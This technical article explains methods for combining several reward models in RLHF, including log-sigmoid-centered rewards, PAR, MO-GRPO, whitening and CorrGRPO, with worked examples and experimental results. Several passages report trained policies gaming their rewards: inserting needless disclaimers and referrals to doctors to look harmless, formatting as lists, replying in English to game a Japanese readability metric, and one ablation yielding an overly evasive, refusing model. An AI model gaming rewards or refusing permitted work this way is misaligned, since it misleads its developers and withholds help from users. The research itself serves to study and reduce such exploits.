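A reward model trained on comparisons does not give this probability directly, so Wang's team calls a response good if annotators would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model this happens with probability $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, which gives

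$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference answer's score removes $c(x)$ before the log-sigmoid function is applied. A model trained directly on good/bad labels doesn't need a reference answer, because the logistic function of its score is already the probability that the answer is good.

Once a response is good, further improvement raises the transformed reward less. Suppose annotators prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their odds of preferring the response to the reference are 99 for the first and 999 for the second, so with $\beta=1$, training on raw scores multiplies the model's odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by $0.999/0.99\approx1.01$. Wang's team doubts that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such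 responses apart, so a tenfold shift would mostly amplify its errors.

### The sum as a logical AND

With two reward models, the goal becomes a response that is good in both respects. If the judgements are independent, the probability of passing both is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_{i,\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The paper's example has two responses that a raw sum cannot tell apart.

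| Response | Beats the reference on A | Beats the reference on B | Product of odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.99 | 81 | 0.446 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.90 | 81 | 0.810 |

A sum of raw scores is the logarithm of the product of odds, so the two responses tie exactly. With the transformed sum and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by $0.810/0.446\approx1.8$. This factor grows as the penalty shrinks, and would be nearly 400 with $\beta=0.1$.

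A raw sum lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on another. The transformed sum limits this. A response that ties with the reference on helpfulness gets a helpfulness score of $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, and the maximum is 0, so making the response more helpful can add at most 0.69. That is too little to offset a harmlessness score of $\log 0.01 \approx -4.6$, which a response gets if it has a 1% chance of beating the reference on harmlessness.

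The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response, so helpful answers may still be riskier on average. The assumption fails, for example, when a user asks about the maximum dose of a drug and raters differ in who they imagine is asking. Raters who imagine a nurse find the answer both helpful and harmless, and raters who imagine someone in crisis find it neither. If the raters split evenly, the answer passes both tests 50% of the time, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 25%.

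The independence assumption matters little in the paper's example. No matter how the judgements depend on each other, the second response passes both tests between 80% and 90% of the time, and the first between 44% and 45%, so the ratio stays between about 1.8 and 2.0. The assumption matters more when both probabilities are near one half, and when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. When the models overlap like this, the sum counts the same quality twice, as a raw sum would.

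DeepMind had used a similar formula for Sparrow two years earlier. The logarithm of Sparrow's reranking score is the sum of the log-sigmoid of the centered preference score and the average log-probability of following each rule. Unlike this formula, Sparrow's centers preference scores on one average for all prompts and divides the rule terms by the number of rules.

### A different exchange rate for each response

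Unlike z-scoring, the LSC transformation has no fixed coefficient. Its slope, which serves as the coefficient for small changes in the raw score, is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial r_i}=1-\sigma(r_i-r_{i,\text{ref}})=\sigma(r_{i,\text{ref}}-r_i)$$

This is the probability that the reference would win, so a raw point counts for more the more likely the response is to fail.

| Raw score relative to the reference | Probability of beating it | Transformed reward | Slope |
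|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

If a response scores two points above the reference on helpfulness and two points below it on harmlessness, a small gain in harmlessness is worth $0.88/0.12\approx7.4$ times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. If the two scores are reversed, the gain in helpfulness is worth 7.4 times as much. During training, the emphasis therefore shifts automatically towards whichever quality still falls short of its reference.

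The reference therefore takes the place of a weight. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the transformed rewards, so they adjust the references instead. Lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. But no reference can raise a slope above 1, and if both references are far above any reward the model can reach, both slopes are close to 1 and the method becomes an unweighted sum of the raw rewards.

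The reference's effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness also depends on the spread of the raw scores. Moving the reference from the median to the 75th percentile raises it by about 0.7 standard deviations. With the spreads used earlier, 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, this increases the slope for a median response from 0.50 to 0.80 on helpfulness but only to 0.59 on harmlessness.

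The method also doesn't give the two rewards equal influence. If the scores are uncorrelated and normally distributed with those spreads, and each reference is at the median, helpfulness accounts for about 95% of the within-prompt variance of the transformed sum, compared with 94% for the raw sum. The transformation has a slope of 0.5 at both references, so the fourfold difference in spread carries over. Harmlessness gains influence only when helpfulness scores rise above their reference or harmlessness scores fall below theirs.

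### Training a model to be helpful and harmless

Wang's team tested the method on human comparisons of answers published by the AI company Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The team used half of each set to train a reward model for that quality. Both reward models were built on T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which the team first fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the helpfulness data.

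A canned reply such as "I can't answer that" can serve as a reference for harmlessness, and the team used variations of it when training on harmlessness alone. No canned reply works for helpfulness, so the reference is an estimate of the score a fairly good response would get, rather than the score of an actual response. To estimate it, the team sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, scored them, and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score on a prompt and one for the standard deviation. The reference is the predicted mean plus 0.7 standard deviations, which is the 75th percentile if the scores are normally distributed.

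The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, $w\,r_{\text{help}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}$, with $w$ swept from 0.1 to 0.9. The team compared the two sums in two procedures:

- In best-of-$k$, the fine-tuned model writes $k$ answers and the combined reward picks one, with $k$ up to 191. The best baseline weight was 0.5, and the team set both references at the median.
- In PPO, training ran for 20,000 steps on prompts from the helpfulness data only, because the two goals pull against each other. The best baseline weight was 0.6, so the team raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

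The team thus chose its references after seeing which raw weights worked best. It describes them as probably not optimal.

An answer counted as a win if it beat the fine-tuned model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A random answer from the fine-tuned model would win about 25% of the time if the two scores were uncorrelated, but they were negatively correlated, so it would win less often. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum in both procedures at every distance from the starting model. Models trained on the transformed sum also more often produced answers with similar scores on the two qualities, while models trained on the raw sum tended to produce answers strong on one and weak on the other.

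The advantage seems to have two causes. Close to the starting model, where there is little exploitation of the reward models' mistakes, Wang's team attributes it mainly to the AND effect. Farther away, the baseline's win rate fell as training exploited those mistakes, and the gap widened. In these runs, training on the raw sum pushed harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller stated weight, so the weights were a poor guide to which reward was driving the policy. Training also kept helpfulness scores up, but it did so by exploiting the helpfulness model more than training on helpfulness alone did.

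However, the measure favors the transformed sum, because beating a median on both qualities is almost exactly what that sum rewards. A developer who valued the average of the two qualities might rank the methods differently. The judge, T5-XXL, was a larger model from the same family as the reward models, and the team had trained it on the same preference data. It can reveal errors peculiar to the small reward models, but probably not errors in the annotations.

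Only in the tests with one reward did the team also use an independent judge, asking PaLM 2 which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. Answers from the model trained on the transformed reward again won at every distance. Training on the transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts that raw-reward training had encouraged: formatting answers as lists to look helpful, and telling users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer to look harmless.

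With helpfulness as the only reward, Wang's team tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the cancellation of $c(x)$ predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference did worse than using the raw score. That version sets every prompt's reference at 0, which may lie above every achievable score on one prompt and below every score on another. The team did not repeat these tests with two rewards, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain in the combined setting depends on giving each prompt its own reference.

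### An overconfident reward model

The LSC transformation removes the arbitrary shift but depends on the scale being correct. If a reward model's scores are twice as large as the annotators' choices justify, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is not the probability that annotators would prefer the response to the reference answer. A reward model that overfits its training pairs can easily produce such scores, as the first section explained.

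The damage depends on whether the responses fall above or below the reference. Suppose the scores on quality B in the paper's example double. The raw sum, which was tied, now favors the first response by 11 to 1. The transformed sum still favors the second, by 2.0 instead of 1.8, because both responses were already well above the reference on B, where the curve is nearly flat.

The curve is nearly straight below the reference, so the error remains in the transformed scores. The next table shows two other responses, C and D, before and after the harmlessness scores double.

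| | C | D | Raw sum favors | Transformed sum favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness probability | 0.90 | 0.30 | | |
| Harmlessness probability, correct scale | 0.25 | 0.60 | C by 4.7 | C by 1.25 |
| Harmlessness probability, doubled scale | 0.10 | 0.69 | C by 1.04 | D by 2.3 |

Here the doubled scale reverses the order under the transformed sum but not under the raw sum. One may still prefer D because it is less harmful, but the reversal comes from a training error, not a judgement about harm.

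A developer can check for this error before using the transformation. Suppose the reward model predicts that certain answers will win 90% of held-out comparisons, but they win only 75%. Those answers' scores are twice as large as they should be, since the log-odds are $\ln 9=2\ln 3$ for 90% and $\ln 3$ for 75%, and halving the scores corrects the error. But a correction measured on the starting model's answers may not hold for answers that the policy produces later.

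*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a single reward model's predicted probability that an answer would beat the reference with the rate at which DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge, preferred the answer. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, after which higher predictions were a much weaker sign of better quality. At 0.8 the log-sigmoid still has a slope of 0.2, so training on it still rewards gains that may not be real, though much less than training on the raw score does.

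Label noise also distorts the sum. In the earlier example, agreement was 90% on helpfulness and 65% on harmlessness, so an answer that beats both references by a typical gap has a slope of 0.10 on helpfulness and 0.35 on harmlessness. Training keeps pushing harder on harmlessness mainly because annotators disagreed more about it, whether or not the answer has much room to become safer.

### Other ways of using a reference

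Fu and colleagues proposed using $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, without the logarithm. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR) and average it over several reference answers sampled from the starting model. PAR stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. They argue that large rewards are hard for PPO's value network to predict, and that the resulting errors destabilize training.

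Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, was trained with PPO on a single reward model. The table shows some of the results after one pass through the data. The win rates are measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
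| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Z-scored with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid-centered | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaled with running extremes | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Z-scoring did nothing to prevent the collapse that the raw score produced. The log-sigmoid prevented most of it, and the resulting model scored slightly below the starting model on the adjusted win rate and slightly above it on MT-Bench.

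This comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape. The log-sigmoid run used the 85th percentile as its reference, while PAR compared each answer with ordinary sampled answers, so most early responses in the log-sigmoid run lay on the steep part of the curve. Fu's team also reports a single KL coefficient, 0.005, for its reinforcement learning runs, so some policies may have moved farther from the starting model than others. Wang's team compared policies at equal distances from the starting model, which required $\beta$ values of about 0.01 to 0.11 for the sum of transformed rewards and 0.07 to 0.20 for a raw sum with a helpfulness weight of 0.6.

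PAR's advantage also shrank in other settings. Under GRPO, which has no value network, it ended at a win rate of about 62% on Llama3.1-8B, where the raw reward had fallen to 52%. On Qwen3-4B-Base the raw reward finished slightly ahead, 84% to 81%. A sigmoid without a reference, however, did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference answer per prompt, which agrees closely with the ablation by Wang and colleagues.

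Fu's team did not combine rewards. A sum of sigmoids would equal the expected number of qualities on which a response beats its reference, so it would not act as a logical AND. A response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20 would score 1.19, higher than the 1.15 for a response with 0.60 and 0.55, although the second is more likely to beat the reference on both qualities (33% versus 20%). The sigmoid is also nearly flat far below the reference. Four points below it, the slope is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the log-sigmoid, so making a very harmful answer somewhat less harmful would barely raise its reward.

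Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use only subtraction for the contrastive reward they propose in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before training, they sample up to five answers per prompt from the starting model, and they subtract the mean score of these answers from the reward. With Llama 7B as the base model, people judged the result better than ordinary PPO on 32.4% of harmlessness prompts, worse on 14.7% and equal on the rest. On Anthropic's data as a whole, one automatic judge preferred the new method's answers 54.4% of the time, and a second preferred them 77.2% of the time.

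These gains need not contradict the finding that centering alone changes nothing, since centering can still make PPO's estimates less noisy. Shen's team also changed the scale, multiplying the centered reward by the ratio of the running mean of the raw reward to the running mean of the centered one. This multiplier depends on the arbitrary offset that centering removes. If the means are 5 and 1, the multiplier is 5. Adding 5 to every raw score would leave the preference model unchanged but raise the multiplier to 10, halving the effective KL penalty.

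On helpfulness prompts in these experiments, the margin of wins over losses against PPO rose from 2.9 percentage points with one sampled reference answer to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. Fu's team, however, found little difference between one and ten. The sigmoid may partly explain this, since it limits how much a single unusual reference can change the reward.

Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO, 2024) handles several goals with constraints. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a mixture of rule-based and language-model judges that enforce them. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives the objective for a single task, which is to maximize one reward subject to constraints on the responses and a cap on the KL divergence. A hard constraint is a stricter AND than the log-sigmoid sum, because no amount of reward makes up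 for a violation. It also removes the need to set a trade-off rate between the reward and the constrained quality, though someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

### Later tests with several rewards

One later experiment went back to Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with a fixed threshold in place of a reference for each prompt. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the idea of diminishing returns from economics. They left the helpfulness score alone and transformed the harmlessness score:

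$$u_{\text{harm}}=\begin{cases}2r&\text{if }r\le 0\\ \log(1+r)&\text{if }r>0\end{cases}$$

A raw point of harmlessness counts double below the threshold and a third as much two points above it. The threshold of 0 and the slope of 2 came from a grid search.

The policy and both reward models started from Gemma 2B. A larger Gemma model judged the transformed version's answers more harmless in 75% of non-tied comparisons and more helpful in 52%. About 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The raw-sum baseline had learned obvious tricks, such as adding that it was not a doctor when asked about food and culture.

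The baseline gave both raw scores a weight of 1, whereas the transformed version had parameters tuned on validation data. Better linear weights might therefore have produced part of the gain. Maura-Rivero's team considers a single empirical threshold more principled and scalable than a reference for each prompt. But a single threshold can correct only an offset that all prompts share, and there was no direct comparison with the LSC transformation.

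The slopes alone do not easily explain the team's ablation results. Reducing the slope below the threshold from 2 to 1 should have made harmlessness count for less, but the model became far more evasive, and its helpfulness win rate against the baseline dropped from 52% to 7%. Keeping the slope at 2 and removing the logarithm gave win rates of 60% on helpfulness and 65% on harmlessness. Since the policy can settle into a habit such as refusing, a small change in the reward may lead to a very different model, and the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness at the start of training does not predict the result.

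*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) used the log-sigmoid sum to combine the scores of three ready-made reward models and checked how often the answer people preferred got the highest total. On comparisons from LM-Arena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, the log-sigmoid sum was right 56.58% of the time and a plain average of z-scores 56.49%. On a second benchmark, the figures were 59.54% and 58.93%. The best of the three models did better alone, at 60.43% on LM-Arena and 60.24% on the second benchmark.

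This is weak evidence about the original method because the test departed from its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues z-scored the rewards first, so a difference of 1 no longer corresponded to a fixed change in annotators' odds. They used one median for all prompts as each model's reference. The three models also all judged overall quality, so requiring an answer to pass all three was closer to checking one property three times than to checking both helpfulness and harmlessness. Finally, the test measured agreement with human choices without training a policy, so it left out the setting where the log-sigmoid had its largest advantage.

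## Accurate and readable translation: normalizing each reward separately

Measuring scores against a reference answer still leaves most of the influence with the reward that has the larger spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, equalize the spreads instead. Their method, Multi-Objective GRPO, z-scores each reward separately within the group of responses to a prompt and then adds the results:

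$$A_j^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{r_{ij}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{i1},\dots,r_{iG})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{i1},\dots,r_{iG})}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ on reward $i$, $K$ is the number of rewards, and $G$ is the number of responses. This method normalizes each reward before summing, whereas GRPO sums the rewards first and then z-scores the total.

### Two theorems about influence

Ichihara and colleagues prove one theorem for each order. Each theorem gives the correlation between a single reward and the advantage across responses to one prompt, assuming a very large group.

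In GRPO the advantage is the total reward $R$ minus a constant, divided by another constant, so a reward has the same correlation with the advantage as with $R$. Its covariance with $R$ is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives Theorem 1:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R}$$

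If the rewards are uncorrelated, this correlation is $\sigma_i/\sigma_R$. For the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards used earlier, with spreads of 2.0 and 0.5, the correlations are 0.97 and 0.24. Their squares are the 94% and 6% shares of influence from the first section.

After z-scoring, every reward has a variance of 1 and the $\sigma_i$ drop out. Let $Z_i$ be the sum of reward $i$'s correlations with the other rewards. The sum of the z-scores then has a variance of $K+\sum_j Z_j$, and Theorem 2 follows:

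$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i,A^{\text{MO}})=\frac{1+Z_i}{\sqrt{K+\sum_j Z_j}}$$

For $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.71 with two rewards and 0.58 with three. With exactly two rewards, $Z_1=Z_2$, so both have the same correlation with the advantage even if they are correlated with each other. With three or more, whether the rewards have equal influence depends on the correlations between them.

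Normalize-then-sum is also unaffected by the units of any reward. Replacing $r_i$ with $ar_i+b$, where $a>0$, multiplies both the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation by $a$, so the z-score stays the same. Under GRPO, the shift $b$ has no effect, but the factor $a$ changes the reward's effective weight, as in any raw sum. Under MO-GRPO, developers can't prioritize a reward by multiplying it by a positive constant. They have to weight the z-scores instead, and Ichihara and colleagues leave a weighted version to future work.

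A real group has sample correlations rather than the true ones, and these vary a lot when $G$ is small. With two responses, each reward gives one response a positive z-score and the other an equal negative one. If the two rewards disagree about which response is better, the z-scores cancel, so MO-GRPO learns only from pairs on which both rewards agree.

### A test with three noisy rewards

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the methods on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among fixed options and sees noisy rewards. Each of the 50 options had a hidden value $\mu$, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. All three rewards were $\mu$ plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 for the noise in the first, second and third. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO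 found a better policy sooner, while GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all.

All three rewards favor the same options on average, so this test has no trade-off between goals. It tests whether noise in one reward drowns out the others. When the policy still picks options at random, the correlation with the hidden value is about 0.30 for the raw total and about 0.91 for the sum of z-scores. GRPO could in principle average out the noise, but it would need many more samples. MO-GRPO did well here because the reward with the largest spread was also the least informative. If the reward with the smallest spread had been the noisiest, dividing by the spread would have amplified its noise.

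### English to Japanese

The translation experiment involved a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The team instructed the models to produce easily readable Japanese and rewarded each translation with two automatic metrics. BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with a human reference, and jReadability rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. The team trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on data from the WMT translation competitions of 2021 to 2023 and tested them on the 2024 data. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those of its base model.

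Each cell in the table gives BLEURT, jReadability and the judged win rate against the base model.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Sarashina2.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50.0% | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% |
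| MO-GRPO | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. In an extreme case, the GRPO-trained Llama model responded to a sentence about technology changing people's lives over the past decade with a simpler English sentence, "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". Because jReadability penalizes difficult Japanese words and the reply contained no Japanese, it scored 0.99 on that metric, and it still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese answer scored 0.40 on jReadability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

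The raw totals are 1.56 for the English reply and 1.09 for the Japanese one. In a group of eight with one such English reply and seven identical Japanese ones, GRPO would give the English reply an advantage of about +2.5. MO-GRPO would give it +2.5 for readability and −2.5 for accuracy, which cancel. This happens for any mix of the two replies, because in a group with only two distinct answers, each answer's z-scores on the two rewards are equal in size. In this example, MO-GRPO removes the incentive to switch to English but does not penalize the switch.

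The win rates favor MO-GRPO on every model, but differences in the two metrics do not fully explain them. On Qwen, MO-GRPO left BLEURT unchanged and raised jReadability by only 0.01, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. Either the judge's preference reflects something that neither metric measures, or individual translations changed in ways that the averages do not show. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges.

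Larger groups made the imbalance worse under GRPO. On Sarashina, going from two responses per prompt to six raised jReadability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores changed by no more than 0.01 on either metric. Its BLEURT of 0.69 in the main experiment was close to the 0.70 that GRPO reached when BLEURT was the only reward.

Among larger models, GRPO caused no clear problem on Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised readability by 0.03 without lowering accuracy. On Llama3-8B, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57, and MO-GRPO raised it to 0.62.

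### English to Chinese, and a direct repair

For Chinese, the team replaced jReadability with TRank, a multilingual difficulty score on which lower is easier. After GRPO, most of Llama's outputs were again not in the target language. A language detector classed 68.7% of them as not Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the base model and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Llama's judged win rates were 33.2% with GRPO and 71.7% with MO-GRPO. The gap was smaller for Qwen, at 53.9% with GRPO and 68.1% with MO-GRPO.

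The team then fixed the reward by giving any output that was not in Chinese a very bad difficulty score. Non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, with win rates of 71.5% and 74.0%. With the penalty, GRPO performed as well as MO-GRPO had without it. Most of the original gap came from a single exploit that a language check could prevent, so normalization was most useful as protection against a flaw nobody had noticed yet.

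### What Dr. GRPO separates

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Like GRPO, it adds the raw rewards, so Theorem 1's correlations apply to it unchanged. Any difference between the two methods must come from the size of the updates, either relative to the KL penalty or across prompts.

On the Japanese task, Dr. GRPO moved Llama much less than GRPO did, partly because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Within each domain of the test data, Llama's jReadability scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.23 and its BLEURT scores 0.05 to 0.09. Dividing by a number around 0.2 makes the advantages about five times larger relative to the KL penalty. On the Chinese task, TRank's standard deviation was mostly between 1.0 and 1.5, so skipping the division matters much less. Dr. GRPO's outputs on that task were not in Chinese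 70.7% of the time, slightly more often than GRPO's. These standard deviations are across different texts, and the spreads within each prompt are probably smaller, but the contrast between the tasks should remain.

MO-GRPO's gains do not come from smaller updates in the same way. With two rewards, its advantages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. This exceeds GRPO's standard deviation of 1 unless $\rho$ is −0.5 or lower.

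MO-GRPO can have little to optimize when two rewards strongly oppose each other. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favor long answers with a second reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's reward model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. Dr. GRPO reached 5.90 and 0.34. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter and conflict. But MO-GRPO would have produced the same scores if it had failed to find better answers of the same length, and the test had no outside judge to distinguish between these explanations.

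### Frozen statistics and a test on speech

The benefit may not require recomputing the statistics for every group. Ichihara and colleagues also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on the 2021 data, and kept them fixed during training. The model trained this way did not exploit the readability metric either, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that putting the rewards on a reasonable scale is what matters. They object to fixed statistics because averages differ between kinds of text. Llama's mean jReadability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts, so a fixed mean would make nearly every news translation look worse than average.

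In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) rewarded a voice-cloning text-to-speech model for resembling the target speaker, for being intelligible and for audio quality. They divided each reward by its standard deviation over the whole current batch, then took a weighted sum. When they removed this division, audio quality improved faster and speaker similarity more slowly. The quality scores had the larger spread, so Theorem 1 predicts this result.

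Normalization made the weights easier to interpret, but the developers still had to choose them, and equal weights were not the best choice. Raising the quality weight from 0.2 to 1.0 made quality improve faster and similarity improve more slowly. At 0.2, quality stayed near its starting level. The developers chose 0.4 for quality and 1.0 for the other two rewards because similarity matters most in voice cloning.

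### Correlated rewards and true whitening

Suppose BLEURT and readability are uncorrelated, and a developer adds a second accuracy metric that has a correlation of 0.8 with BLEURT and none with readability. With equal weights, the sum of the three z-scored rewards has a variance of $3+2(0.8)=4.6$. By Theorem 2, each accuracy metric has a correlation of $1.8/\sqrt{4.6}\approx0.84$ with the sum, and readability has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{4.6}\approx0.47$. Together, the accuracy metrics account for 78% of the variance, whereas BLEURT alone accounted for 50% before the developer added the second metric.

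Whitening in the strict sense removes the correlation before adding. For two z-scored rewards $z_1$ and $z_2$ with correlation $\rho$, the sum $z_1+z_2$ has a variance of $2(1+\rho)$, the difference $z_1-z_2$ has a variance of $2(1-\rho)$, and the two are uncorrelated. The usual symmetric form of whitening divides the sum by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and the difference by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, and then recombines them into two uncorrelated rewards. Of all the ways to whiten, this one keeps the new rewards closest to the originals. If the developer gives them weights $a$ and $b$, the coefficients on $z_1$ and $z_2$ are

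$$v_{1,2}=\frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\pm\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

With equal weights of 1, the second term is zero, so each accuracy metric gets a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{1.8}\approx0.75$, while readability keeps a coefficient of 1. The table compares this with the plain sum and with a stronger correction that multiplies the weights by the full inverse of the correlation matrix.

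| Method | Coefficients | Correlation with the total | Share, accuracy / readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of z-scores | 1, 1, 1 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.47 | 78% / 22% |
| Whitening | 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.58 | 67% / 33% |
| Full inverse | 0.56, 0.56, 1 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 53% / 47% |

Whitening creates three uncorrelated components and gives each a third of the variance, so accuracy still gets two thirds. This would hold even if the two accuracy metrics were almost identical, so whitening reduces double counting but does not eliminate it. The full inverse makes all three rewards equally correlated with the total. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, describe three possible meanings of a weight: the importance of a raw reward, which leads to plain summing; of an uncorrelated component, which leads to whitening; or of a reward's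 covariance with the total, which leads to the full inverse. They chose the second and did not pursue the third.

The formula also shows why whitening fails when two rewards are nearly identical. As $\rho$ approaches 1, $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ approaches 0, so whitening greatly magnifies the small difference between the rewards. With unequal weights, this difference comes to dominate the total and the lighter reward gets a negative coefficient. Setting $v_2<0$ and squaring gives the exact condition:

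$$\rho>\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the coefficients are 2.94 and −2.01, so training pushes the second reward down. Olaleye and colleagues saw this when they used almost identical rewards for accuracy and format to train a model on mathematics problems. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, even though it had a positive weight of 0.3.

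Equal weights prevent a reversal with two rewards but offer less protection with three. Suppose the two accuracy metrics have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and their correlations with readability are 0.1 for the first and 0 for the second. Whitening with equal weights then gives the metrics coefficients of 0.06 and 1.32. One metric has almost no effect even though the two agree almost perfectly, and which one it is depends on the small difference in their correlations with readability.

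Moderate correlations can also turn a reward's positive weight into a negative coefficient. In tool-calling runs with weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for format and 0.3 for length, the average correlations gave coefficients of 1.05, 0.30 and −0.15. Olaleye and colleagues compared whitening with GDPO, which z-scores each reward within its group without removing correlations. With these three rewards, whitening reached 3.8% higher training reward in all seven random seeds, but slightly lower accuracy on held-out examples. With four rewards, training reward was 3.9% higher and held-out accuracy was 0.03 lower. Their version of whitening also computed its statistics over the batch rather than each group, so some of these differences may not be due to whitening.

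Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used whitening when it trained its LongCat-Flash model. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the correlations with a running average, wait five training steps before using them, and whiten only rewards that occur together in a task. Three of their four tasks, including mathematics and code, have two rewards, which they add with equal weights. If those two have equal variance, the formula gives both a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which changes how strongly the task affects training but not the balance between its two rewards. Whitening can change the balance substantially only in the writing task, which has three rewards.

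### CorrGRPO: a new denominator for the same sum

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use correlations in another way. They add the raw rewards with their stated weights, as in GRPO, but replace the standard deviation of the total with the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix:

$$A_j^{\text{Corr}}=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\rho_{lm}}}$$

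For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, whatever their units. Hu and colleagues want correlations among small-scale rewards to affect the size of the update. In GRPO, these correlations have little effect when another reward has a much larger spread.

CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it multiplies the GRPO advantage of every response to a prompt by the same positive number. This preserves the ratios between the coefficients and the order of the responses. With spreads of 2.0 and 0.5, harmlessness has 6% of the influence under both methods. In the example with two accuracy metrics, CorrGRPO would not reduce accuracy's share of the influence.

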